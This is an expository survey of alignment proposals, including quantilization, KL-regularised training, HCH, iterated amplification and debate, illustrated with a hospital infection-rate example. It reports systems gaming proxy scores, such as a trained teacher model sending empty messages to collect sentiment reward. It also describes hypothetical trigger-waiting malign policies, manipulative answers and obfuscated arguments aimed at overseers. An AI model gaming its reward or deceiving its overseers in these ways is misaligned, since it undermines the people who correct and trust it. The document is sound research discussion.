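Taylor arrived at the same method from Goodhart's law. Suppose the score is accurate on average for the plans people normally write, but may be badly wrong about a few. A plan with a tiny base probability can have an enormous error with little effect on that average, so a maximiser may pick a plan whose score is badly wrong. If the errors fall in the worst possible places, a quantilizer with a suitable q does best.

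The hard part is establishing that a plan is rare. If managers write a disastrous plan three times in 10,000, a record of 10,000 plans has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A hospital's managers might see no danger in such a record, although at q = 0.01 the quantilizer could pick that plan 3 per cent of the time. Errors that most managers share are worse, because they aren't rare.

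### Good plans that people would seldom write

The limit on harm also limits success. Suppose one manager in a million would think of an excellent ventilation plan. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks that plan at most once in 10,000 times, the same limit that applies to an equally rare disaster. It never picks a plan that no manager would write.

*renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a person and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. The AI can't solve them the way the person does, so its imitation of the person usually produces a wrong grid. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base distribution will probably fail too, even though the AI could solve the puzzle by its own method. This is why Taylor and colleagues considered the base distribution the main problem for quantilizers. A plan drawn from it at random must be safe,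 and one drawn at random from its top 1 per cent must also be likely to succeed. They also doubted that imitation would scale to work such as designing a new type of jet engine. Copying an engineer might require a detailed model of her psychology, which could be harder to build than a machine that does engineering.

The guarantee doesn't protect the unseen benefits of human plans either. Suppose half of the managers' plans have a side effect that saves ten patients, and the other half have one that kills ten. These effects cancel on average, so nobody notices a problem. If the harmful half score better, the quantilizer will choose from them and lose the benefits that made up for the deaths. The managers' expected harm, counting only the bad side effects, was already large. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

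*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better a plan can be than its score. If there is instead only a limit on how much worse a plan can be than its score, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee. With neither limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

### Many choices and many hospitals

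The limit applies only to a single choice. In the plan that stops testing ward by ward, if a manager has a one in ten chance each month of suspending tests on another ward, ten suspensions in ten months would happen about once in ten billion times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would suspend tests on another ward every month, because suspensions lower the recorded rate more than anything else managers propose and so fill the top tenth of the ranking. After ten months, all the tests would be gone. Each suspension would be only ten times as likely as under the manager, but all ten together would be ten billion times as likely.

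The hospital can prevent this by ranking complete ten-month schedules and choosing once. At q = 0.1, the chance of stopping all the tests is then at most one in a billion. But the quantilizer has less room to improve on the manager. To keep the same overall limit with ten separate choices, it could discard only about the worst fifth of the plans each time.

Taylor compared the two methods with a game in which a player names a number between 0 and 1, scores that many points, and then plays again. Random picking averages 1 point over the two rounds. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top eighth of numbers in each round averages 1.875, but it makes some pairs of numbers 64 times as likely as under random picking. One that picks from the top eighth of pairs averages about 1.67 and makes no pair more than eight times as likely.

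Separate choices are less worrying if their harms add up, because ten choices at q = 0.1 would then do at most ten times the harm of the manager's ten choices. Taylor showed why designers shouldn't assume that harms add up. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with even odds of either in the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, yet together the trades could encode a dangerous AI. The example is contrived, and Taylor thought repeated quantilization was usually safe, but she knew of no satisfactory condition that allowed it while ruling out cases like this.

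Choices in different places can interact in the same way. Suppose one manager in a hundred would deal with an outbreak by borrowing nurses from a neighbouring hospital. In a region of a hundred hospitals, this does no harm, because only about one would be borrowing at any time. But if every hospital uses a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and borrowing nurses scores best, they will all try to borrow at once and none will have nurses to lend. The plan's base probability doesn't reveal this risk, because the plan is harmless only when few hospitals follow it.

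### Ranking steps instead of plans

A designer could also apply the ranking inside a plan, by having the model propose several next steps in its reasoning and choosing among the best. This involves many small choices, so the limits multiply across them, and it changes the reasoning more deeply than ranking finished plans does.

Suppose a manager working out a plan has five chances to ask whether the number of tests has fallen. She asks 60 per cent of the time at each chance, so she never asks in about 1 per cent of her plans. Reasoning that omits the question tends to lead to lower recorded rates. A machine that keeps the 40 per cent of steps with the lowest expected recorded rates will therefore omit the question all five times. A machine that applies the same 40 per cent cutoff to whole plans has at most a 2.6 per cent chance of picking a plan without the question.

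When a machine ranks whole plans, it can pick only plans that a manager might have thought through, and the ranking affects only how often each one appears. When it ranks individual steps, it can combine steps that are each quite common into a plan that almost no manager would have followed. Ranking whole plans isn't always safe either. At q = 0.01, the 1 per cent of plans in which the manager never asks about the tests could fill the entire top fraction.

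Ranking steps makes more sense if the score instead measures how sound managers judge each step to be. Dewey wanted people to endorse a system's reasoning, and managers rating for soundness would favour the step that checks the tests. Selecting steps by these ratings would then strengthen the manager's judgment instead of removing it, but it would also strengthen the raters' shared blind spots at each step.

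### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, in each of which the score given to the AI differed from the one that mattered:

- In a driving game, a car between two hills should reach the finishing line quickly, but the AI's score was how far to the right the car was. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A simulated robot should move forward for as long as possible, but its score was how far it leaned forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
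- In a pinball game, the AI should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely. The score given to the AI included those points, and the maximiser trapped the ball.

The base distributions came from people's recorded attempts: 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Carey trained some networks to imitate all of each set and others to imitate only the best-scoring part.

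The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games by the measure that mattered. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, with q = 0.01, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball, and that guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks learned from a limited set of examples and copied them imperfectly. In these games, selecting the better attempts worked well for avoiding a maximiser's failures but did not reliably improve on people.

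### The KL penalty

A quantilizer with a very small q must generate an enormous number of plans to find the few that score high enough. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers have more often used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce high-scoring answers directly, while penalizing it for departing from an imitative model. According to Cohen and colleagues, all the leading language models in 2024 were trained this way.

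The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. If the trained system picks plan *x* with probability *P(x)* and the imitator picks it with probability *Q(x)*, then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P(x)* ln(*P(x)*/*Q(x)*).

The KL divergence is zero when the system and the imitator agree exactly, and infinite if the system ever does something to which the imitator gives zero probability. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The designers train the system to maximize its average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number they choose.

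*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result, in which the system's probability for a plan with score *R(x)* is proportional to *Q(x)*e<sup>*R(x)*/β</sup>. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that this is also how a belief changes when evidence arrives. The imitator's probability, *Q(x)*, is the initial belief about which plan to write, and the score acts as the evidence.

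Suppose the hospital's imitator improves hygiene with probability 89.9 per cent, changes nothing with probability 10 per cent, and stops the tests with probability 0.1 per cent. The score is the fall in the recorded rate, which is 1.2 percentage points for improving hygiene, 0 for changing nothing, and 4 for stopping the tests.

| β | Improve hygiene | Change nothing | Stop testing | KL from the imitator |
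|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 95.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.8% | 22.9% | 1.10 nats |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 0.001% | 98.8% | 6.76 nats |

At β = 1, the system mostly shifts from doing nothing to improving hygiene, which is what the hospital wants. Reducing β to 0.25 makes it stop the tests almost every time. A plan's probability depends exponentially on its score, so a modest change in β can turn a rare plan into the usual one.

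A quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become, whereas the KL penalty depends on the average departure from the base distribution. In this example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would stop the tests at most 10 per cent of the time. Its KL from the base distribution is ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and another system with the same KL could stop them about 75 per cent of the time.

### How reward-seeking exploits an imitator's uncertainty

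A penalty for departing from the manager's own behavior would be infinite for anything she never does. But the designers have only an imitator of her, and Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how much protection can be lost by using the imitator instead.

Suppose the manager would never stop the tests, but the imitator is uncertain and gives that plan a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is still an excellent copy by the usual measure, because the manager's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, although its divergence from the manager is infinite. A system that always stops the tests incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. Quantilizers have the same weakness, because their guarantee is relative to the base distribution, which here comes from the imitator. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer using this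 imitator could have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the tests.

An imitator should be most uncertain in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that predicts the manager by Solomonoff induction. For any program that has predicted her well, there is a malign hypothesis that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the hospital's first day with more than 1,500 patients, and then predicts whatever actions would earn nearly the highest possible reward. The malign hypothesis needs a little extra code to describe the reward, the event and how to search for a rewarding plan. If this code takes 20 bits, the malign hypothesis has about a millionth of the first program's weight, and this ratio stays the same until the event.

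A pure imitator would follow the malign hypothesis about once in a million times. A reward-seeking system can wait for the event and then follow the hypothesis every time, which adds at most about 14 nats in total to its divergence from the imitator, however long it continues. A tiny weight is enough here because the reinforcement learner searches for the hypothesis, whereas the malign programs that worried Christiano needed a large weight to control an imitator's predictions.

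More training data helps very little, because something simple and new is always about to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The designers would need a fairly tight limit on the KL divergence over the system's whole lifetime to rule out the reward-seeking policy, and this would also limit how much the system could improve on the manager.

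This result is about an ideal method that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a nearly state-of-the-art pretrained model. One copy played a student in a written conversation. They used reinforcement learning to train another system to play the teacher, and rewarded it according to a separate program's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. They found a fixed penalty hard to tune, so they gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

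The teacher learned to send empty messages because the student tended to do the same in reply, and the program that measured feeling rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it at the start to establish this pattern, after which each further empty message used almost none. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it kept up the pattern of empty messages only part of the time.

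A budget of 10 nats allows the system to produce a kind of conversation that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even this proportion of real conversations had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The imitator apparently gave silence a higher probability than people would because it was a simple pattern to continue. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the one trained with a 20-nat budget 89 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with a 10-nat budget 85 per cent of the time.

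In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average penalty per token was smaller, but silence was at least as common as in shorter ones. A developer who looks only at the penalty per token could therefore underestimate how much a system's behavior has changed.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that reinforcement learning can find and amplify simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't show that the plans with the highest reward are simple, which the theorem also requires. Only six training runs succeeded, and the worst outcome was a teacher being rude.

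### An imitator that rules out what it isn't sure of

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the one that defers to its demonstrator when its leading models disagree. As long as one of those models is exactly right about the manager, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. The system's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the manager. If she would never stop the tests, the imitator gives stopping them zero probability, and a system with any finite KL limit can't choose that plan. They describe this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

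Sometimes every action will exceed the system's limit, and it will have to stop and ask for help. No one knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues think a group of networks could be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the model that mattered. They claim only that the method could lead to systems "decently" better than people, since forbidding radically inhuman behaviour may also forbid some of the best ideas.

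### Scores with very large errors

The score, like the imitator, has errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked how large those errors can be before a KL penalty stops helping. They treat the score as an answer's true value plus an error. Whether the penalty helps depends on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how quickly larger ones become rarer. The probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, but it falls more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, so enormous errors remain possible there.

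Suppose scores are heavy-tailed, with a 1/*t*³ chance of a score above *t*. A system could behave normally 99.99 per cent of the time and give answers that score over a million the rest of the time. Its average score would rise by at least about 100, but its KL from the imitator would be only about 0.003 nats. If the chance of a score above *t* were e<sup>−*t*</sup> instead, the same change would produce a KL of about 100 nats.

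If the imitator's scores have a heavy tail, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score by going further out in that tail, while its KL divergence from the imitator stays arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme scores come from errors, the system's answers are on average no more valuable than the imitator's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they prove a similar result for a machine that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold and raises the threshold indefinitely, which resembles a quantilizer with an ever smaller q. The limit on the quantilizer's harm still holds for any given q, but past some point a smaller q only selects for larger errors.

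If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes the answers better and better. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, networks that learn from human ratings to score text. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with the larger one. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1 per cent of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

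That is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny share of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward model could still be misleading. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that pushing a reward model's score too high makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because whatever produces a large error may also make an answer bad. The hospital is a simple example of this problem. Its recorded infection rate can't fall below zero, so the score has no heavy tail, but the plan with the largest error is to stop testing, which also leaves infected patients untreated.

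## Can idealised human deliberation go further than real people can?

A quantilizer picks only plans that some manager would write, and its managers work under ordinary conditions, with limited time and knowledge. Idealised deliberation keeps the manager's way of thinking but gives her better conditions.

Since 2004, researchers have proposed several definitions of what she would then conclude.

### What people would want if they knew more

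The earliest of these definitions is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for a friendly AI. It depends on distinguishing what people decide from what they want. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains this with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this helps him by handing over box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

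Yudkowsky applied the idea to much larger changes than supplying one missing fact. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

At the hospital, a manager who asks for a lower recorded infection rate will withdraw the request once she learns that the AI would achieve it by stopping the tests. Predicting this is no harder than predicting Fred's choice, but it is much harder to predict what she would want if she were more the person she wished to be. She might wish she were bolder, and a bolder manager might take more risks with patients. The phrase "more the person she wished to be" doesn't specify which of her wishes about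 herself to grant, in what order or how far.

### A simulated person with vast resources

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write a definition precise enough for a machine to use. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out, instead of stating it directly.

Christiano's formalisation first defines a person mathematically, as the simplest model that fits a record of her inputs and outputs. It then places this simulated person in a favourable environment, with vast time and computing power, and lets her work out how good various outcomes would be. The process ends with a number, which the AI acts to make as high as it can. The AI can reason about what the simulation would produce without anyone having to run it, as a mathematician can reason about the result of a calculation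 too long to carry out.

Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. The first part also relies on finding short programs that fit the data, the method that later led him to worry about malign hypotheses. He came to think that this part had never really been necessary.

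One critic worried that the AI, which aims for a high number, might manipulate the simulated person. She may think about AIs like this one while she deliberates, so the AI might gain some influence over her conclusions and get her to define goodness as something easy to produce. The reply was that the AI can't control a program that takes no notice of it. That would answer the worry if she never thought about the AI, but she probably will, because she has an enormous amount of time and is trying to decide what the AI should do.

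### One hospital question through two levels of HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), Christiano described a process in which a person answers questions with help from a machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer if she had the same machine. The process doesn't require superhuman patience from anyone. Christiano called it the best precisely specified model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one.

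Suppose the hospital's manager has an hour to decide how to lower the recorded infection rate. She can ask two copies of herself one question each. Each copy also has an hour and can question two more copies, who work alone. The answers use the made-up figures from earlier.

| Who answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1a | How many patients would really catch an infection under each plan? | 50 if nothing changes, 35 with better hygiene, 20 without the 200 sickest patients, and 50 or more without testing |
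| Copy 1b | What share of infections would the tests find? | 80 per cent under the first three plans, and none without testing |
| Copy 1 | Which plans lower the rate by reducing real infections? | Better hygiene, and turning away the 200 sickest |
| Copy 2a | What would happen to the 200 patients at home? | They would go untreated, and some might die |
| Copy 2b | Would the hospital's figures include those deaths? | No |
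| Copy 2 | Would any plan hurt people whom the figures leave out? | Yes, turning away the 200 sickest |
| The manager | How should the hospital lower its recorded rate? | Improve hygiene |

This answer took seven hours of thought in total, although nobody worked for more than one hour. If each person could question ten copies and the tree had six levels below the manager, it would contain 1,111,111 hours of work. One person working without sleep would need about 127 years to do the same amount, and would forget her early work before she finished. HCH removes the limits of time and fatigue, but each copy still thinks exactly as the manager does.

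The result also depends on which questions the manager asks. Turning away the sickest looks like the best plan on copy 1's evidence alone, since it leaves the fewest real infections. She rejected it because she thought to ask about people the figures leave out. If she had asked about cost instead, the copies might have answered every question correctly and still left her with the wrong plan. More levels wouldn't reliably help, because a question that doesn't occur to her may not occur to her copies either.

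The unlimited version of HCH also has a logical problem. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that a definition that refers to itself may have many solutions, some of them weird. Suppose the manager trusts the machine completely and repeats whatever answer it gives. Any answer, such as "Stop testing", then satisfies the definition, because the machine gives it, she repeats it, and the machine has imitated her perfectly. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this, since the copies at the bottom have no machine to repeat.

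### Training a model to replace the copies

No hospital has a million copies of its manager. *Iterated amplification* is Christiano's method for approximating them with machine learning:

1. The hospital trains a model to imitate the answers the manager gives after thinking briefly.
2. She answers harder questions with several copies of this model as assistants.
3. The hospital trains a second model to imitate the answers that she and her assistants produce together.
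4. The second model replaces the assistants, and the process repeats.

Each round adds roughly one level to the tree, but the hospital only has to run the latest model and a few copies of it. Christiano's hope that each AI could train a faster successor relies on this mechanism.

The method needs no theory of correct reasoning, but it does need a way to divide hard thinking into pieces. Christiano argued in the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that MIRI needed such a way too. MIRI's pieces had to be simple enough to run on transistors, such as a single step of logical deduction, and researchers had to work out every response in advance. His own pieces only had to be simple enough for a person. He concluded that anybody who solved MIRI's problem would also solve his, but not the reverse.

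Wei Dai didn't see why a finished theory of reasoning would help. The theory might be that an agent should search its options for the one that ranks highest by its own values, which is no use to someone who has a day to live and doesn't know what her values are. Dai seems right, because HCH has to rely on people as they are, and a theory for an agent with clear goals wouldn't help them divide up a question about what to want.

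### Good people in a bureaucracy that nobody understands

Yudkowsky wrote out his objections to amplification in March 2018, and MIRI published them with Christiano's replies. He began with a version of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that such a system understands nothing. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese even though the man didn't. The lesson he drew was that if the room orders a meal, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

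The same could happen to good intentions. Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano for a picture of amplification at work, and Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Each member may be kind and sensible, but their kindness can't guide a decision that none of them understands.

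Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses calculus. He considered people who know only arithmetic in the morning, are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening, and then disappear. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method, unless they blindly operated the parts of an AI they didn't understand. Such an AI would not inherit their values. He had also gathered that the people in the system might be less clever than average, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

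Christiano replied that bad goals come from particular kinds of optimization, the search for whatever scores best. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no dangerous searching, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people could still carry out a dangerous search together. For example, if the bureaucracy looked for answers that its members would rate highly, it might find answers that manipulate them. The dispute was therefore about whether hard thinking can be divided up without that kind of search. Christiano proposed finding and trying simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

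The small hospital tree doesn't raise this problem, because the manager could understand every answer she received. At the top of the six-level tree, she would see ten answers summarising more than a million hours of work. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a manipulative answer, there would be a 67 per cent chance of at least one in the tree. Most such answers would probably do little damage before reaching her. But manipulative answers are designed to get past their readers, so ordinary error rates are a poor guide to how far up the tree they would get.

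Yudkowsky also objected to a comparison Christiano liked, between amplification and AlphaGo. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, trains a network to predict the result of the search, and then searches again with the better network. Amplification has a similar cycle, but in Go the rules determine who won, which keeps the cycle directed at winning. Suppose instead that there is no such check, that a network does a little better when it runs for longer, and that designers train the next network to jump straight to the first one's conclusions. If those conclusions stop improving after a while, the designers have no outside score to show it. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than a person thinking for an unlimited time, but he thought that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

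### How close the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky was attracted to the proposal's use of exact imitation, because a perfect copy of a decent person has that person's properties and no others. Ordinary training can't guarantee this, a difficulty he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes will accept a program whether or not it has such side effects.

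He didn't know how quickly this protection would weaken as the copy became less exact, and he thought it depended on the kind of error. A copy exactly like Christiano but with five fewer IQ points would still be trustworthy, whereas one that merely seemed human to a human judge might have any fault that people can't detect.

Exact copying is also harder than it sounds. A program that played Go so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell their games apart would be a greater achievement than one that could beat him. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and that somebody would have to make it safe before asking it to imitate anyone.

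Christiano agreed that he couldn't count on perfect imitation, and hoped to rely on two kinds of checking instead. In *informed oversight*, a more capable overseer, here the person with her team of assistants, examines a weaker model's actions with some access to the thinking behind them. The other kind looks for situations in which a model would behave very badly, or for proof that there are none. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed". He may well be right that the checks are feasible, but they change the argument for the method, because its safety would come much more from catching bad behaviour than from copying a person.

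The two also discussed training a very large number of predictors and discarding the dishonest ones by comparing them with real people. Yudkowsky imagined a dishonest predictor that replaces the true message with a harmful one a millionth of the time, at each of a billion vulnerable points. Each comparison with a person would lower its relative odds by only one part in a million, because it gives the true messages almost their full probability. A million comparisons would reduce those odds by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million by about a thousand. Each comparison takes a day of somebody's thinking, so seven million would take around 19,000 years of human effort. Christiano guessed that a cleverer test would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors for other reasons. He also accepted that the method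 has to be efficient, since he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

After the language model GPT-3 appeared, Christiano argued that events had gone against Yudkowsky's 2018 claim that it was "a pretty huge ask" to imitate people well enough to preserve their intelligence and goodness. Christiano now expected inexact imitations to do useful work while broadly sharing people's common-sense view of what they ought to do. Soares was not persuaded, because he thought a weak system that often behaves well might behave differently once it became powerful. He also still doubted that a difficult insight could be split among many harmless reasoners, and thought there was little evidence either way.

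### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Soares's doubt has a well-known human example. Alex Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, asked about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was known for answers that seemed to come from nowhere. Ramanujan was once given a puzzle about a street of more than 50 but fewer than 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The task is to find the length of the street and the house for which the numbers on either side have the same total. He answered at once with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to his mind.

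Christiano wanted HCH to "epistemically dominate" the AIs it oversees. Roughly, it should know everything relevant that an AI knows, so that the AI can't use private knowledge against it. Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results by breaking them into explicit steps, because mathematicians have checked most of them that way. But he saw no reason to think that explicit steps would have produced Ramanujan's intuitions. An AI that proved theorems as Ramanujan did might therefore know things that no tree of ordinary people could discover.

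A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* answered that the flashes of insight are partly legend. If the street has *n* houses and the special one is number *x*, the two totals are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2*n* + 1)² − 8*x*² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which a specialist could notice within a minute. Mathematicians have long solved such equations with continued fractions. The solutions for *n* are 1, 8, 49, 288 and so on, so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before going to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him.

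This is a good answer about Ramanujan, but a person can work something out without being able to say how, and HCH can use only what its members can write down for one another. Christiano's own answer was that HCH may trust an intuition it can't explain as long as the intuition keeps proving correct. HCH needs more of an explanation when the same intuition suggests other claims that nobody can check. The danger is a process that gives true answers to earn trust that it intends to exploit later. To detect such a process, HCH has to understand what is going on inside it.

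In a comment on Zhu's question, Dai guessed that HCH would have to find out why the theorem-proving AI works and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate any computation of size *N* with a budget of some constant times *N*, but Dai thought the budget needed could easily grow faster than that. If a program takes a million steps and the constant is 10, HCH has a budget of ten million steps. If understanding a program took the square of its number of steps, HCH would need a trillion. It might also have to develop new theory, for instance about logical uncertainty, one of the problems on MIRI's list. Another commenter suggested that HCH could treat any computation it can't understand within its budget as suspect. That would be safer, but the hospital would reject some excellent advice that a less careful rival would accept.

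### What happened when people tried it

The research nonprofit Ought set out to test whether people can divide up thinking in this way, an idea it called *factored cognition*. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Some of the claims were false. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some of the false claims by noticing implausible steps. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

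That result is a reason for caution about HCH, because the whole tree depends on short judgments made with little context. But it is a small result from an early method, and the participants were not copies of one person. Copies of a single manager would disagree less, but they would also share her mistakes.

Beth Barnes and Christiano studied a related method called debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The judge doesn't have to explore the whole tree, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest branch of the other's argument. In their experiments, people played the AIs' part and debated difficult physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics, with one debater defending a wrong answer. Some dishonest debaters avoided refutation by using vague or shifting definitions, and allowing cross-examination helped counter this.

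*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how debate can fail when a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a serious mistake that nobody can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell the judge which step to reject.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different, very large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. Her opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but no known method would let him find the factor in a reasonable time. If he challenges a range at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know which claim is false either.

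The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because many true conclusions need one. HCH has the same problem, even though it has no debaters. A million copies might build a case for a hospital plan in which every step looks sound to the copy that checks it, even though the plan is dangerous.

### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It gives the two debaters different jobs:

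1. The prover breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. In the example of the 600-digit number, he can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the claims are treated as independent, the prover's conclusion has a probability of only 37 per cent, so she hasn't established it. To win, she would have to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is, so she has no better estimates to offer. For any range without a factor, his estimate is only a tenth of a percentage point too low.

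The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. This removes the dishonest side's main advantage in an obfuscated argument, which was the ability to create an impossible amount of work for the honest side.

The most important assumption is *stability*, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The argument about factors fails this condition, because raising each claim's probability from 99.9 to 100 per cent raises the conclusion's from 37 to 100 per cent. An honest prover couldn't use it even for a number that was prime, and would have to find a more stable argument. Mathematicians have such arguments for primes. It is much less clear that one exists for the claim that a regional hospital plan is safe, because that claim may rest on thousands of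 smaller ones, any of which could be disastrous if false.

The proof also applies only to debaters who play well, and training might not produce them. Its standard of correctness is the person's verdicts on the simplest claims, but Ought's participants often couldn't agree on such verdicts.

### When more thinking drives people apart

Christiano's answer about Go relied on people converging if they think for long enough. Dai has argued that without easy ways to check ideas, such as experiments or mathematical proofs, human thinking tends to diverge, as it has in politics and religion. He thinks most questions about values lack such checks.

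Suppose each round of deliberation shifts an opinion by a random error of typical size 1. After 100 rounds the typical total error is 10, and after 10,000 rounds it is 100. If a check removes half of the existing error in every round, the typical error never grows beyond about 1.2, however long people deliberate. In this simple model, the extra time that idealised deliberation provides makes the answer worse unless there is such a check. Real opinions don't move at random, and a shared bias would make them drift faster by pushing them in one direction.

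Dai also worried about the conditions in which people would deliberate. Christiano's 2012 proposal gave the simulated person a fairly benign environment, though one very different from any in which people are known to have made philosophical progress. In his later proposals, people have to judge messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure, and some may be designed to mislead them.

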